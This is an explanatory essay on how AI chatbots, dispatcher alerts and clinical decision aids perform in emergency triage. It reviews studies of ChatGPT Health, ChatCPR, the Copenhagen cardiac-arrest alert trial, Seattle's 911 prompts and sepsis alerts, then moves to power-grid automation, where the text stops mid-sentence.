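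In their summary, Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute this to friends and family playing symptoms down. But some of the added opinions raised a false alarm instead, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were toward less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed an opinion, 30 stayed within the range the doctors accepted. In urgent and emergency cases with a single correct letter, under-triage was slightly less common with an added opinion (13%) than without one (18%), though the difference could be chance. A relative's view can therefore change the advice in a borderline case, but the study doesn't show that it makes the AI miss a clear emergency.

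### The same cases in other formats

According to Pulse, a publication for British doctors, OpenAI responded that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. The study's prompt did differ from a normal conversation. It told the model to use only the information in the message, and to choose a lettered option even if it would normally ask a question first.

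Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in their region, so they gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original prompt, a version rewritten in a patient's own words, and versions that allowed free-text answers or required a letter. Two AI judges converted each free-text answer to a letter.

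| Wording and type of answer | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, with a letter | 17% | 82% |
| Original wording, free text | 35% | 81% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 50% | 79% |
| Patient's wording, letter only | 21% | 84% |

The medical facts were the same each time, yet the share of emergencies that were under-triaged ranged from 17% to 50%. Accuracy across all the vignettes barely changed, so an overall score would not have shown the difference.

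Every free-text answer counted as under-triage had recommended same-day care. The scale had no option for that, and the judges chose "within 24 to 48 hours". In 60% of all free-text answers to the patient's wording, going to the emergency department depended on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked at least one direct question. These percentages are approximate because they come from a keyword search. For the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models advised checking blood sugar and ketones, the acids that build up without insulin. They told the patient to get seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. That last condition is sensible because a patient without a meter still knows what to do.

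The models wrote a new answer for each format, so the experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. The effect was reversed in the same researchers' earlier experiment with their own asthma case, where three of five models chose the letter for emergency care in at most 24% of attempts but recommended emergency care every time in free text. Requiring a letter can therefore hide good advice or make vague advice clearer, depending on the case.

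Neither study measures how often chatbots miss emergencies among real users. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that one version of ChatGPT Health repeatedly gave the wrong advice for one kind of asthma attack, if their three doctors were right about its urgency. The doctor who audited a sample of answers for the replication disagreed with them about the asthma case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that other models' scores depend on the format, but that doesn't rule out a fault in ChatGPT Health, which chose a two-day wait even though emergency care was one of the options. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes on the variants that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used, so an under-triage rate of 25% is a fairer comparison with their results than 52%.

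Ramaswamy and colleagues don't appear to have replied publicly to the replication, but they answered a similar objection during peer review, when a reviewer suggested letting the model respond freely. Ramaswamy said the letters were a deliberate choice that made answers easier to compare and left less to interpretation, and the team added the restriction to its list of limitations. They also acknowledged the small number of emergencies but maintained that the failures were unambiguous and could harm patients. The team plans to test updated versions, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

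### Missed emergencies and false alarms in other tests

Other tests have found lower rates of missed emergencies, with large differences between models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test on questions about breathing and lung problems. ChatGPT-5.5 treated 8% of the high-risk cases as less urgent than they were, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Each percentage is based on only 50 answers.

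In psychiatry, by contrast, chatbots mostly overstate urgency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) found that 97.1% of the chatbots' 786 errors, across all levels of urgency, were in this direction. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%). Conditions were unusually favourable for spotting emergencies, since the typical message was over 500 words long and contained every relevant fact. Clinicians who rated the same cases agreed with one another only 63% of the time, so some of these errors may be matters of opinion.

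A frightened person rarely writes a long, careful description of the emergency, so the chatbot often has to choose between asking for a missing fact and giving advice without it.

### When a question is worth the time

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether 11 models could choose correctly between asking for more information and recommending self-care, a non-urgent appointment or urgent care. Its 500 cases were built from medical conversations and consultations, and the models had to choose at each stage as the patient's information was revealed. When asking was right, the models asked only 19% of the time, or 33.5% with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment instead.

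A question can therefore be valuable, but the benchmark doesn't account for the time it takes, because the patient's next message is already written and the model never has to wait for someone to find a thermometer. GPT-5.5 also helped construct the cases and scored the answers, though people reviewed samples of its scoring. The benchmark provides better evidence that models skip useful questions than that they should ask more of them in an emergency.

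A clarifying question is worth the patient's time only if a likely answer would change the instruction. Before asking, the chatbot should give any instruction that is safe whatever the answer, as with the opening message about rinsing the eye.

In the asthma example, a woman writes at 2 a.m. that she has been wheezing for 12 hours and that four uses of her inhaler have helped only partly. By the standard Ramaswamy and colleagues' doctors used, she should go to an emergency department now. The chatbot could ask her age, but no likely answer would change that. It could ask for a reading from a peak flow meter, which measures how fast she can breathe out, but she might spend five minutes looking for one. A better question is whether she can say a full sentence in one breath. If she can't, she needs an ambulance. Otherwise, someone could drive her.

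The chatbot can put that question in the instruction so she doesn't have to reply: "You need emergency care now. If you can't say a full sentence in one breath, or you aren't sure, call an ambulance. Otherwise, get someone to drive you to the emergency department now."

Some invented numbers can illustrate what this saves. Suppose 30% of people who send such a message need an ambulance, and each minute they delay calling does them 1 unit of harm. A needless ambulance does 3 units of harm, mostly to other patients. One in ten of the people who need an ambulance misjudges their breathing, goes by car and suffers 10 units of harm as a result. A sender takes 90 seconds to type a reply and read the next message, but 10 seconds to test their own breathing.

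| What the chatbot does | Calculation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tells everyone to call an ambulance | 0.7 × 3 | 2.1 |
| Asks the question and waits for a reply | 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 | 0.75 |
| Puts the question inside the instruction | 0.3 × 1/6 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 | 0.35 |

Under these assumptions, sending everyone by ambulance would be best only if a needless ambulance caused a loss of less than 0.5. The table also leaves out people who never reply, and they are the strongest reason not to wait for an answer. Someone too breathless to type gets no instruction from a chatbot that asks first, and the people who stop replying may well be the sickest.

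If the doctor who audited the replication is right about the asthma case, the woman may not need the emergency department tonight. Her answers to questions about her breathing would then affect where she goes and how soon, so the questions would be worth more time. The chatbot could still begin with safe advice, such as sitting upright and waking someone who can stay with her.

A condition inside an instruction works only if the person can check it immediately. It is easy to try speaking a sentence, but few people have a ketone meter, so advice that depends on one needs to include what to do without it. Some conditions are also hard to check alone. For example, a person having a stroke may not realise that their speech is slurred.

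The best time to ask also depends on what is missing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from tasks for AI agents, then supplied it at different points in the work. In one set of tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of tasks. Learning the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but learning it halfway through raised it only to 44%. Details about which data to use stayed useful for longer, but agents that received them almost at the end did worse than agents that never received them (25% against 33%).

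The models' own timing was poor. In a separate set of 300 sessions, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

These were office, software and coding tasks, not emergencies. Nothing got worse while the agent waited for an answer, and a late question mainly wasted work the agent had already done. But the distinction between kinds of information probably also applies in emergencies. Whether a collapsed man is breathing determines what the caller should do next, so that question should come first. Questions about his age and medication can wait until the ambulance is on its way.

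### Coaching someone through CPR

Cardiac arrest leaves the least time for questions. Chest compressions during CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation) keep some blood moving until a crew arrives, and dispatchers often have to teach CPR over the phone. ChatCPR, an AI system, gives the same kind of coaching. Its developers published a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in May 2026, and UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes the results.

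The researchers first tested general models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in simulated emergencies that ranged from a drowning to a collapse while jogging. On average, the models covered 90% of the basic steps, such as where to press on the chest and how fast, and 70% of the more advanced steps, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions. The researchers then built ChatCPR from CPR guidelines and dispatcher training materials, and revised it to correct specific failures. It covered every step in the same simulations.

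Next, they compared its instructions with those of dispatchers in 12 recorded 911 calls:

| | Dispatchers | ChatCPR |
|---|---|---|
| Basic steps | 85% | 100% |
| More advanced steps | 63% | 99% |

The gap is large, and it suggests that software could usefully remind a stressed dispatcher of a missed step. But the callers in the recordings were responding to a human dispatcher, not ChatCPR, so the comparison can't show whether they would have understood the software, trusted it or kept going when they got tired. A real caller might be shouting for a neighbour or unable to roll the patient over.

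The scores also measure how completely each side gave the instructions, not how soon chest compressions began. A dispatcher who leaves out a minor detail may get compressions started sooner than one who explains everything first. ChatCPR also had an advantage on a checklist based on guidelines because its developers built it from guidelines.

The dispatcher had given CPR instructions in all 12 calls, so the comparison leaves out calls in which the dispatcher never realised that the patient was in cardiac arrest, although slow recognition is one of the main avoidable delays. A better trial would include such calls and measure the time to the first compression and the quality of the compressions. Researchers could start with volunteers and a mannequin that records both.

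The ChatCPR team wants real-world testing, human oversight and integration with existing 911 systems. Integration matters because a person who opens an app instead of calling 911 may get excellent coaching while no ambulance is on its way. The app's first instruction should be to call 911 and put the phone on speaker. If a dispatcher is already coaching the caller, slightly different instructions from the app could do more harm than good.

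### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states that Claude should direct users to emergency services or give them basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, even if the business that deployed Claude has restricted it to another subject. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. The constitution forbids manipulating people by creating false urgency, so it doesn't permit Claude to frighten users into calling an ambulance just in case.

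Anthropic ranks broad safety, which includes not undermining human oversight of AI, above helpfulness. The two don't conflict when Claude tells someone to call an ambulance, since anyone is already free to call one.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In versions of the Spec from 2025, OpenAI asked models to treat signs of imminent harm with care and urgency, even if a business had deployed the model for something else, such as customer support. It also asked them to give suitable safety advice and encourage people to seek expert help where appropriate. OpenAI revises the Spec regularly, so the wording may have changed.

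These rules determine whether a model should mention help, but not how soon. A model could follow both companies' rules and still put the emergency number at the end of a long answer. The companies could usefully add a rule that when someone's life may be at risk, the first sentence must tell the user what to do.

Published rules also don't guarantee consistent behaviour. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a US crisis line, 988, when patients described suicidal thoughts. It appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results, which had no bearing on the danger. For a warning this important, a simple rule that always shows the crisis line may be better than letting a model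 judge when to show it.

### Refusals and disclaimers

Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot, "My son just drank the drain cleaner I bought from you." A chatbot restricted to orders and returns might reply that it can help only with purchases. A safer refusal would be: "Call an ambulance now. I can't help with medical questions here, but the dispatcher can tell you what to do." This reply respects the shop's restriction and takes no longer to read. Someone who invented a poisoned child to get around the restriction would gain nothing from being told to call an ambulance.

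Disclaimers cause a milder version of the same problem. Hua and colleagues cite an adult reading speed of about 238 words a minute, so a 40-word opening about not being a doctor takes about ten seconds to read. The wording may do more harm than the delay, because a user who is first told that the chatbot can't give medical advice has less reason to trust the instruction that follows. A developer who wants the disclaimer can put it after the instruction.

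Long, careful answers can also make the instruction hard to find. Hua and colleagues cite ChatGPT-5.5's reply to someone who wrote only, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" It starts well by telling the user to sit or lie down. It then lists about a dozen signs that call for 911, explains what health organisations say about them, and suggests several harmless causes. The questions that could help distinguish an emergency from a harmless cause come after about 160 words, which take about 40 seconds to read and may take a dizzy person longer.

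Everything in the reply may be accurate, but the user has to do the triage. A shorter version could keep the first instruction and ask only about the most telling signs: "Sit or lie down now. Call 911 if you have chest pain, trouble speaking or weakness on one side, or if you've fainted. If not, did this start suddenly?" It would miss some of the rarer warning signs on the long list. Researchers could test with volunteers whether more people would act correctly on the short version, which would be more informative than another comparison of letters.

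Hedging about the diagnosis does less harm if the instruction is firm, as in the earlier chest pain example. But "consider seeking medical attention if you are concerned" leaves a worried person to judge whether the situation is serious enough to get help.

### What it costs to send everyone

A developer who fears lawsuits over missed emergencies could make the chatbot recommend urgent care in every doubtful case, at the risk of more false alarms. CARE-Bench illustrates this trade-off. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of cases that needed it and recommended it in 16.5% of cases that didn't. Gemini Pro missed 37.3% of urgent cases but recommended urgent care in only 6% of the others.

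Suppose 1,000 people consult each model and 20 of them need urgent care. GPT-5.5 would miss about 2 of the 20 and needlessly send 162 other people for care. Gemini Pro would miss about 7 and needlessly send 59. GPT-5.5 would therefore catch between five and six more urgent cases but raise about 103 more false alarms, or roughly 19 for each additional case caught. If urgent cases were ten times as common, that ratio would fall to fewer than two. The right balance for a chatbot on a hospital's emergency page could therefore be quite wrong for one that people ask about diets.

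Catching one heart attack may justify nineteen needless visits. In CARE-Bench, urgent care includes a same-day appointment, so many of these visits wouldn't require an ambulance or an emergency department. But Hua and colleagues cite research that links crowded emergency departments to delayed care and worse outcomes.

That harm can grow suddenly when a service is nearly full. In a hypothetical town with ten ambulances, each call occupies an ambulance for an hour on average. If eight calls an hour arrive at random and crews take them in order, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 12 minutes for a free ambulance. One more call an hour raises the average to 40 minutes. A needless call therefore does little harm at a quiet time but can delay several other people on a busy night.

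Dispatchers send crews to the most urgent cases first, which protects someone in cardiac arrest from much of the delay that less urgent calls cause. A chatbot can lean toward telling people to call emergency services when someone's life may be in danger, because a dispatcher will still assess the call. It has less reason to do so for mild symptoms that a pharmacist, a nurse line or a clinic could help with without occupying a crew.

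Dispatchers can set the right priority only if callers describe the problem clearly, which is hard in a panic. After telling the woman with asthma to call, the chatbot could give her companion one sentence to read aloud: "Asthma attack for 12 hours, inhaler isn't working well, and she can't finish a sentence."

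## Advice to dispatchers and clinicians: when a fast warning changes nothing

The dispatcher who answers that call may be getting advice from an AI system too. Dispatchers can catch the system's mistakes, but they may also ignore it when it is right.

### The Copenhagen trial

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested an AI system on emergency calls in Copenhagen between September 2018 and December 2019. Every second, the model used everything said so far to calculate the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. When the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher a conspicuous alert or hid it. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a doctor-staffed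 unit immediately.

The main comparison covers 654 confirmed cardiac arrests for which the model generated an alert:

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 151 seconds | 149 seconds |

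All these differences could be due to chance (for recognition, P = .15). A rough calculation from the counts puts the effect on recognition between 2 percentage points worse and 7 points better. The alerts may therefore have helped a little, but the trial gives no sign of the ten-point improvement it was designed to detect. An improvement that large turned out to be impossible because dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests.

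Recognition was so high partly because the comparison included only arrests that the model had flagged, which are probably easier for people to recognise too. The system processed 169,049 calls in all, including 1,110 confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of these and the model 85.0%.

The model was also faster, generating an alert on average 83 seconds into the call, about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. When the system hid the alert, the gap was 22 seconds, so seeing the alert barely sped up dispatchers. Based on the Dutch survival figures, 20 seconds would change the probability of survival by about 2%, though those figures are for delay to an electric shock rather than to chest compressions.

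In the group with alerts, dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests, but they recognised at least 90 others without starting CPR instructions. In some of those 90 or more calls, the caller couldn't reach the patient. In the rest, a prompt to begin coaching, which is the job ChatCPR was built for, might have helped more than an alert that the patient was in cardiac arrest.

### Were dispatchers wrong to ignore the alerts?

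Only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions of cardiac arrest. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had seen and accepted every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. The total number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have risen by only 2.7%, because about two-thirds of the false alerts concerned patients who received a full response anyway.

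A dispatcher deciding whether to overrule their own judgement needs to know how often the model is right when it disagrees with them. Dispatchers and the model disagreed on about 1,573 alerts (54 plus 1,519). Only 54 of these, or 3.4%, were real arrests, so dispatchers who trusted their own judgement were right about 28 times out of 29.

Even so, accepting the alerts could have been the better policy. Suppose that recognising an arrest during the call raises the patient's chance of survival by five percentage points. Recognising the 54 extra arrests would then save 2.7 more patients on average. The extra responses would save lives overall if fewer than about one in 560 caused another patient's death by keeping a crew busy. That may well be true on a quiet night, but not when every crew is out.

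The protocol also left out an option between ignoring the alert and sending a full response. The dispatcher could have asked, "Is he breathing normally? Watch his chest and tell me each time it rises." Ten extra seconds on each of the 1,573 disputed alerts would have totaled less than four and a half hours over the 16 months. Adding this check seems the most promising change to the design, though the trial did not test it.

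The trial had other weaknesses. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts and improved on the other calls too. Blomberg and colleagues say they should have given the dispatchers more training. Their servers were too small, and the system missed a quarter of all calls. The main comparison left out calls without an alert, so it couldn't show whether the absence of an alert falsely reassured dispatchers when the model missed an arrest.

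Later studies confirmed that software can detect emergencies in recorded calls. In a Swedish study from 2021, Byrsell and colleagues ran a model on 851 recordings of cardiac arrest calls. The model took a median of 72 seconds to recognise an arrest, compared with 94 for the dispatchers. In 2023 a Danish team reported that its software recognised about 63% of strokes in recorded medical calls, compared with about 53% for the call-takers. But neither study tested whether dispatchers would act on an alert, because nobody saw one during a live call.

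### Seattle's prompts work in the other direction

Michael Sayre, the medical director of Seattle's fire department, co-authored the Copenhagen trial. Seattle also uses software from Corti, the company that made the Copenhagen model. The Copenhagen alerts called for a larger response, but Seattle's live prompts suggest sending a caller to the nurse line instead of dispatching an ambulance.

This changes which mistake is more dangerous. A dispatcher in Copenhagen who accepts a false alert sends a crew on an unnecessary trip, while a dispatcher in Seattle who accepts a mistaken prompt may leave a patient who needs an ambulance waiting hours for one. A dispatcher who ignores a Seattle prompt usually just sends the response the caller would have received without the software.

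*Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the department doesn't penalise dispatchers for ignoring prompts. The department hoped the prompts would make dispatchers refer callers more consistently, but Sayre said in 2025 that they hadn't. Referrals did rise, so the prompts may have influenced dispatchers more than the Copenhagen alerts did. But Seattle didn't hide any prompts at random, and other changes could explain part of the rise.

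When the nurse line opened in 2022, the department exempted ambulances ordered by its nurses from the city's time standards and tracking, according to FireRescue1. Pamela Hogan was waiting for one of these ambulances. The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response, settled the lawsuit over her death in the summer of 2026. At a council hearing that September, the committee's chair pointed out that the city couldn't know whether her wait was unusual. The city would need the contractor's agreement to bring back time standards, and the current five-year contract dates from 2025.

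A dispute in November 2026 was about what the department had known from the start. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that the 2019 warning about bias came from a city technology officer. Her recommendations included that the department plan to share details with the public, but they apparently had almost no effect. The department used the live prompts for more than two years without telling callers or holding a public review. This is the background to the experts' call, reported by FireRescue1, to suspend the software.

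The department calls its approach conservative, but in June 2026 it had no figures showing whether callers were better or worse off. In September officials said that the University of Washington was evaluating the program. The city publicly reviewed another Corti product, an app that transcribes paramedics' conversations with patients, before it reviewed the software that influences who gets an ambulance. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers the transcription app. Crews have to tell patients about it, and patients can refuse.

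Suspending the prompts would protect callers from mistaken referrals, but some patients with minor problems might then occupy crews that others need. The city could learn more by hiding half the prompts at random, as Copenhagen did, and recording every caller's wait and outcome. It should at least track those waits while the prompts remain in use. Sayre has said the next step is to use the system on more serious calls, where a mistake could do more harm.

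### Seeing the advice first or thinking first

Over-reliance, the opposite of ignoring good advice, means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong. A common remedy is to make people reach their own judgement before they see the advice, but in an emergency the patient may not have time for that.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) measured the delay in a game where members of the public prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Players had to work out the best medicine from the symptoms and a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less suitable one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some players saw the recommendation with a short explanation straight away. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

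Some of the 316 players in the main experiment had timers on their screens. Players earned full marks for the best medicine and half marks for the less suitable one.

| Condition | Average score | Time per patient | Followed poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, advice first | 77% | 76 seconds | 41% |
| No timer, own answer first | 79% | 79 seconds | 36% |
| Timer, no AI advice | 51% | 44 seconds | – |
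| Timer, advice first | 74% | 41 seconds | 59% |
| Timer, own answer first | 76% | 55 seconds | 44% |

Without a timer, answering before seeing the advice took only 3 seconds longer. With a timer, it took 14 seconds longer, an increase of about a third. People who answered first followed bad recommendations less often and apparently gained about as much from good ones, but the two-point difference in score could be chance.

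At these speeds, someone who saw the advice first could treat about 29 patients in 20 minutes, and someone who answered first about 22. If many casualties were waiting, the seven extra patients would probably matter more than a two-point difference in score. With one patient and a risky, irreversible treatment, answering first might be worth the extra 14 seconds. Going by the Dutch figures, that delay would lower the probability of surviving a cardiac arrest by about 1.4%, so answering first would have to prevent enough mistakes to make up for it.

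Some people benefited much more than others from answering before seeing the AI's advice. Players who relied heavily on the AI early in the session usually continued to do so. In an exploratory analysis of hard questions under time pressure, answering first raised these players' average score from 55% to 70%. The other players scored about as well when they saw the advice first, and they were faster. Making everyone pause would therefore slow down people who already check the advice, without making them more accurate.

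Hurrying can also become a habit. In a separate experiment with 159 people, those who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it disappeared. A clinician who learns to accept advice quickly on a busy shift might do the same on a quiet one, although the participants were laypeople solving puzzles with all the facts on the screen.

Time pressure can still cause problems when people make their own judgment before seeing AI advice. For *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) recruited 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. In some rounds they earned a bonus for a correct answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds.

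When ChatGPT explained the advice, the time limit made people less likely both to accept correct advice and to reject wrong advice. Across the whole experiment, the evidence was clearer for over-reliance, the failure to reject wrong advice. ChatGPT could write a fluent reason for either answer, so a convincing explanation didn't show that the advice was right. People in a hurry need a reason they can check quickly, such as "the caller said he is gasping", more than a well-written paragraph.

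A pause causes the least delay if it appears only when the person and the software disagree. The disputed alerts in Copenhagen came from fewer than 1% of the calls the system processed. An extra question on those calls would not have slowed the rest.

### Alerts also take attention

Even advice that people don't follow can slow them down, because they have to read it. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of a defence company to protect a simulated site by sending a drone, guards and other units to deal with intruders, attacks and false alarms. In quiet sessions, five threats appeared one after another over ten minutes. Busy sessions had 14, and several could be active at once.

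In half the sessions, an assistant based on OpenAI's models suggested the next step. It usually responded within ten seconds, and most of its suggestions seemed sensible to the researchers. But in busy sessions, participants investigated 67% of the threats with the assistant and 84% without it, so about two more of the 14 threats went unexamined when they had the assistant. They fully resolved about the same share either way, just over 40%.

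Eye tracking suggests why. Participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant and about a quarter less time watching the simulation. The advice appeared as dense text in a separate window, and the software didn't have the units' locations. Participants also trusted the assistant less in busy sessions, when they most needed help.

This was a small test of a prototype with people who had no military experience, so experts with a better display might do well. The result does fit the prediction in the 1988 study of fire officers that aids offering options could make people perform worse under time pressure. A faster model would shorten the wait for the text but not the time needed to read it. When demand is high, a mark on the map might work better than a paragraph.

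Hospitals have a similar problem on a much larger scale. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond slowly to alarms, or stop responding, because so many require no action. At a hospital in San Francisco, Drew and colleagues recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients in one month. Most were silent, but nurses heard hundreds of thousands. The researchers reviewed about 12,700 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false. In a children's hospital, Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses and found that they responded more slowly after a run of alarms that had needed no action.

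A new alert can therefore make the existing ones less effective. Suppose a ward's alarms detect ten real emergencies a day, and nurses respond promptly to 95% of them. A more sensitive system detects two more emergencies but adds 200 false alarms, and nurses now respond promptly to only 75% of the real emergencies detected. That is nine prompt responses a day instead of 9.5. Developers who report only how many cases their software detects will miss this decline.

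### What sepsis alerts have achieved

Sepsis alerts are the best-studied hospital alerts. Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment with antibiotics and fluids can save lives. In a study of about 49,000 patients in New York State, Seymour and colleagues found that each hour of delay in completing the initial treatment was associated with roughly 4% higher odds of death. A doctor can therefore usually spend a few minutes checking a sepsis alert, which would be far too long in a cardiac arrest.

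A poor model can burden staff with alerts and still miss most of the patients who have the condition. In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis model that Epic, a supplier of medical records software, had sold to hundreds of hospitals. At the alert level they studied, the model would have flagged 18% of all hospital patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Epic has since revised the model.

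Later work at Michigan showed another way such alerts can look more useful than they are. The model used patients' records, which included signs that doctors already suspected an infection. When the researchers counted only the scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection, the model did little better than chance. An alert that arrives after the doctor has begun to investigate may be accurate without saving any time.

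A system called TREWS had better results. Adams and colleagues studied it in five US hospitals, and their 2022 paper covers 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they had received antibiotics. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

That difference is between patients whose clinicians responded promptly and patients whose clinicians didn't, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. It doesn't measure the benefit of the alert itself, because all 6,877 patients had one. An invented example shows how the comparison can mislead. Of 1,000 flagged patients, half have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, while the other half have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians confirm 80% of the obvious cases within three hours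 but only 20% of the confusing ones.

The prompt group then contains 400 obvious and 100 confusing cases, and 60 of those 500 patients die, or 12%. The slow group contains 100 obvious and 400 confusing cases, and 90 die, or 18%. The death rate differs by six points even though prompt confirmation saved nobody. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many such differences, but they couldn't adjust for everything. A ward with enough staff to answer an alert quickly may also give better care in other ways. The bias can also make prompt confirmation look less helpful than it is if clinicians respond fastest to the patients closest to death.

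Studies that compare periods with and without alerts avoid that problem. In 2024 Boussina and colleagues reported on COMPOSER, a system that alerted nurses to possible sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments. After it was introduced, the death rate among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend, but other changes in care at the same time could have contributed.

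The strongest evidence I know of comes from a randomised trial of a much simpler alert.

Also in 2024, Arabi and colleagues reported a trial with about 60,000 patients in 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia. The wards switched on their alerts in random order. Patients triggered an alert if they had at least two of three conditions: fast breathing, low blood pressure and reduced alertness. The adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts. However, the trial ran during the Covid-19 pandemic, which made it difficult to separate the effect of the alerts from other changes. Emergency resuscitation calls and new kidney replacement treatment also became more common with the alerts.

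These results suggest that sepsis alerts can save lives, but they don't show that a more complicated model saves more lives than a simple rule. To compare the two fairly, researchers would randomly assign wards to one or the other, with the same staff and treatment plan. They should count how many patients got treatment sooner because of the alert, and how much time staff spent on false alerts.

### Designs that have some evidence behind them

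Clinicians in a hurry may need both the facts and a recommendation. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (*To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, 2025) designed a display for treating trauma patients and tested it in an online experiment with 35 medical providers from six health systems. One version summarised information about the patient, and another added a recommendation. Providers were more likely to make the correct decision with both than with no AI support.

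The experiment also found that recommendations involved a trade-off between accuracy and time, and that providers disagreed strongly about whether they wanted them. A team leader who dislikes the recommendation might ignore the whole display, including the facts. A sensible compromise would be to always show the most important facts and let each team decide beforehand whether to show the recommendation as well, since changing a setting would be harder while treating a bleeding patient.

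The alien game also supports showing advice immediately, as long as the advice is usually good and mistakes do limited harm. Some evidence supports making people who tend to over-rely on AI answer first, but only on hard questions. An emergency service could identify these people by including wrong advice in training simulations and seeing who follows it. It could then ask them to answer first when the case is difficult and there is time.

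The sepsis trial supports alerts for a condition that staff can check and treat by an agreed routine, not for every risk a model can detect. Before a new alert goes live, a hospital could run it silently for a month and count how many alerts each nurse would receive and how many would come before staff had noticed the problem. If most would arrive too late to help, the hospital can drop the alert before it interrupts anyone.

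For cardiac arrest calls, I would test the extra question about breathing before testing a louder alert or a better model. Researchers could show the question on a random selection of disputed calls and measure the time until someone starts chest compressions. They should also include calls without an alert, to check whether dispatchers have started to treat the lack of one as evidence against cardiac arrest.

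## Power grids and other systems that fail in seconds

A dispatcher can usually spare ten seconds to ask whether a patient is breathing normally, but grid operators may not have that long. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, the collapse took 27 seconds from the first large loss of generation. An AI advisor could have written a few sentences in that time, but an operator would still have had to read them, agree with them and act. Engineers therefore leave the fastest decisions to equipment that follows fixed rules, which people choose and test well in advance.

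### From milliseconds to minutes

Supply and demand on a power grid must match at every moment. The current alternates at a steady frequency, 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators have to carry its share, which slows them and lowers the frequency. If the frequency falls far enough to damage generators, they disconnect themselves, which lowers the frequency further.

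Protective relays are the first to respond when something goes wrong on a power grid. A relay measures the current or voltage on a piece of equipment and opens a circuit breaker if the reading indicates a fault. When a power line touches a tree, the relay and breaker typically disconnect it in about a tenth of a second. If they had to wait for someone's approval, the fault could destroy equipment and disturb the grid over a wide area.

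Over the next few seconds, power stations with spare capacity automatically raise their output. If that isn't enough, automatic load shedding cuts off some customers so that the others keep their power. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, a standard from the body that sets reliability rules for North American grids, gives these settings for larger utilities in the northeastern US and neighbouring parts of Canada:

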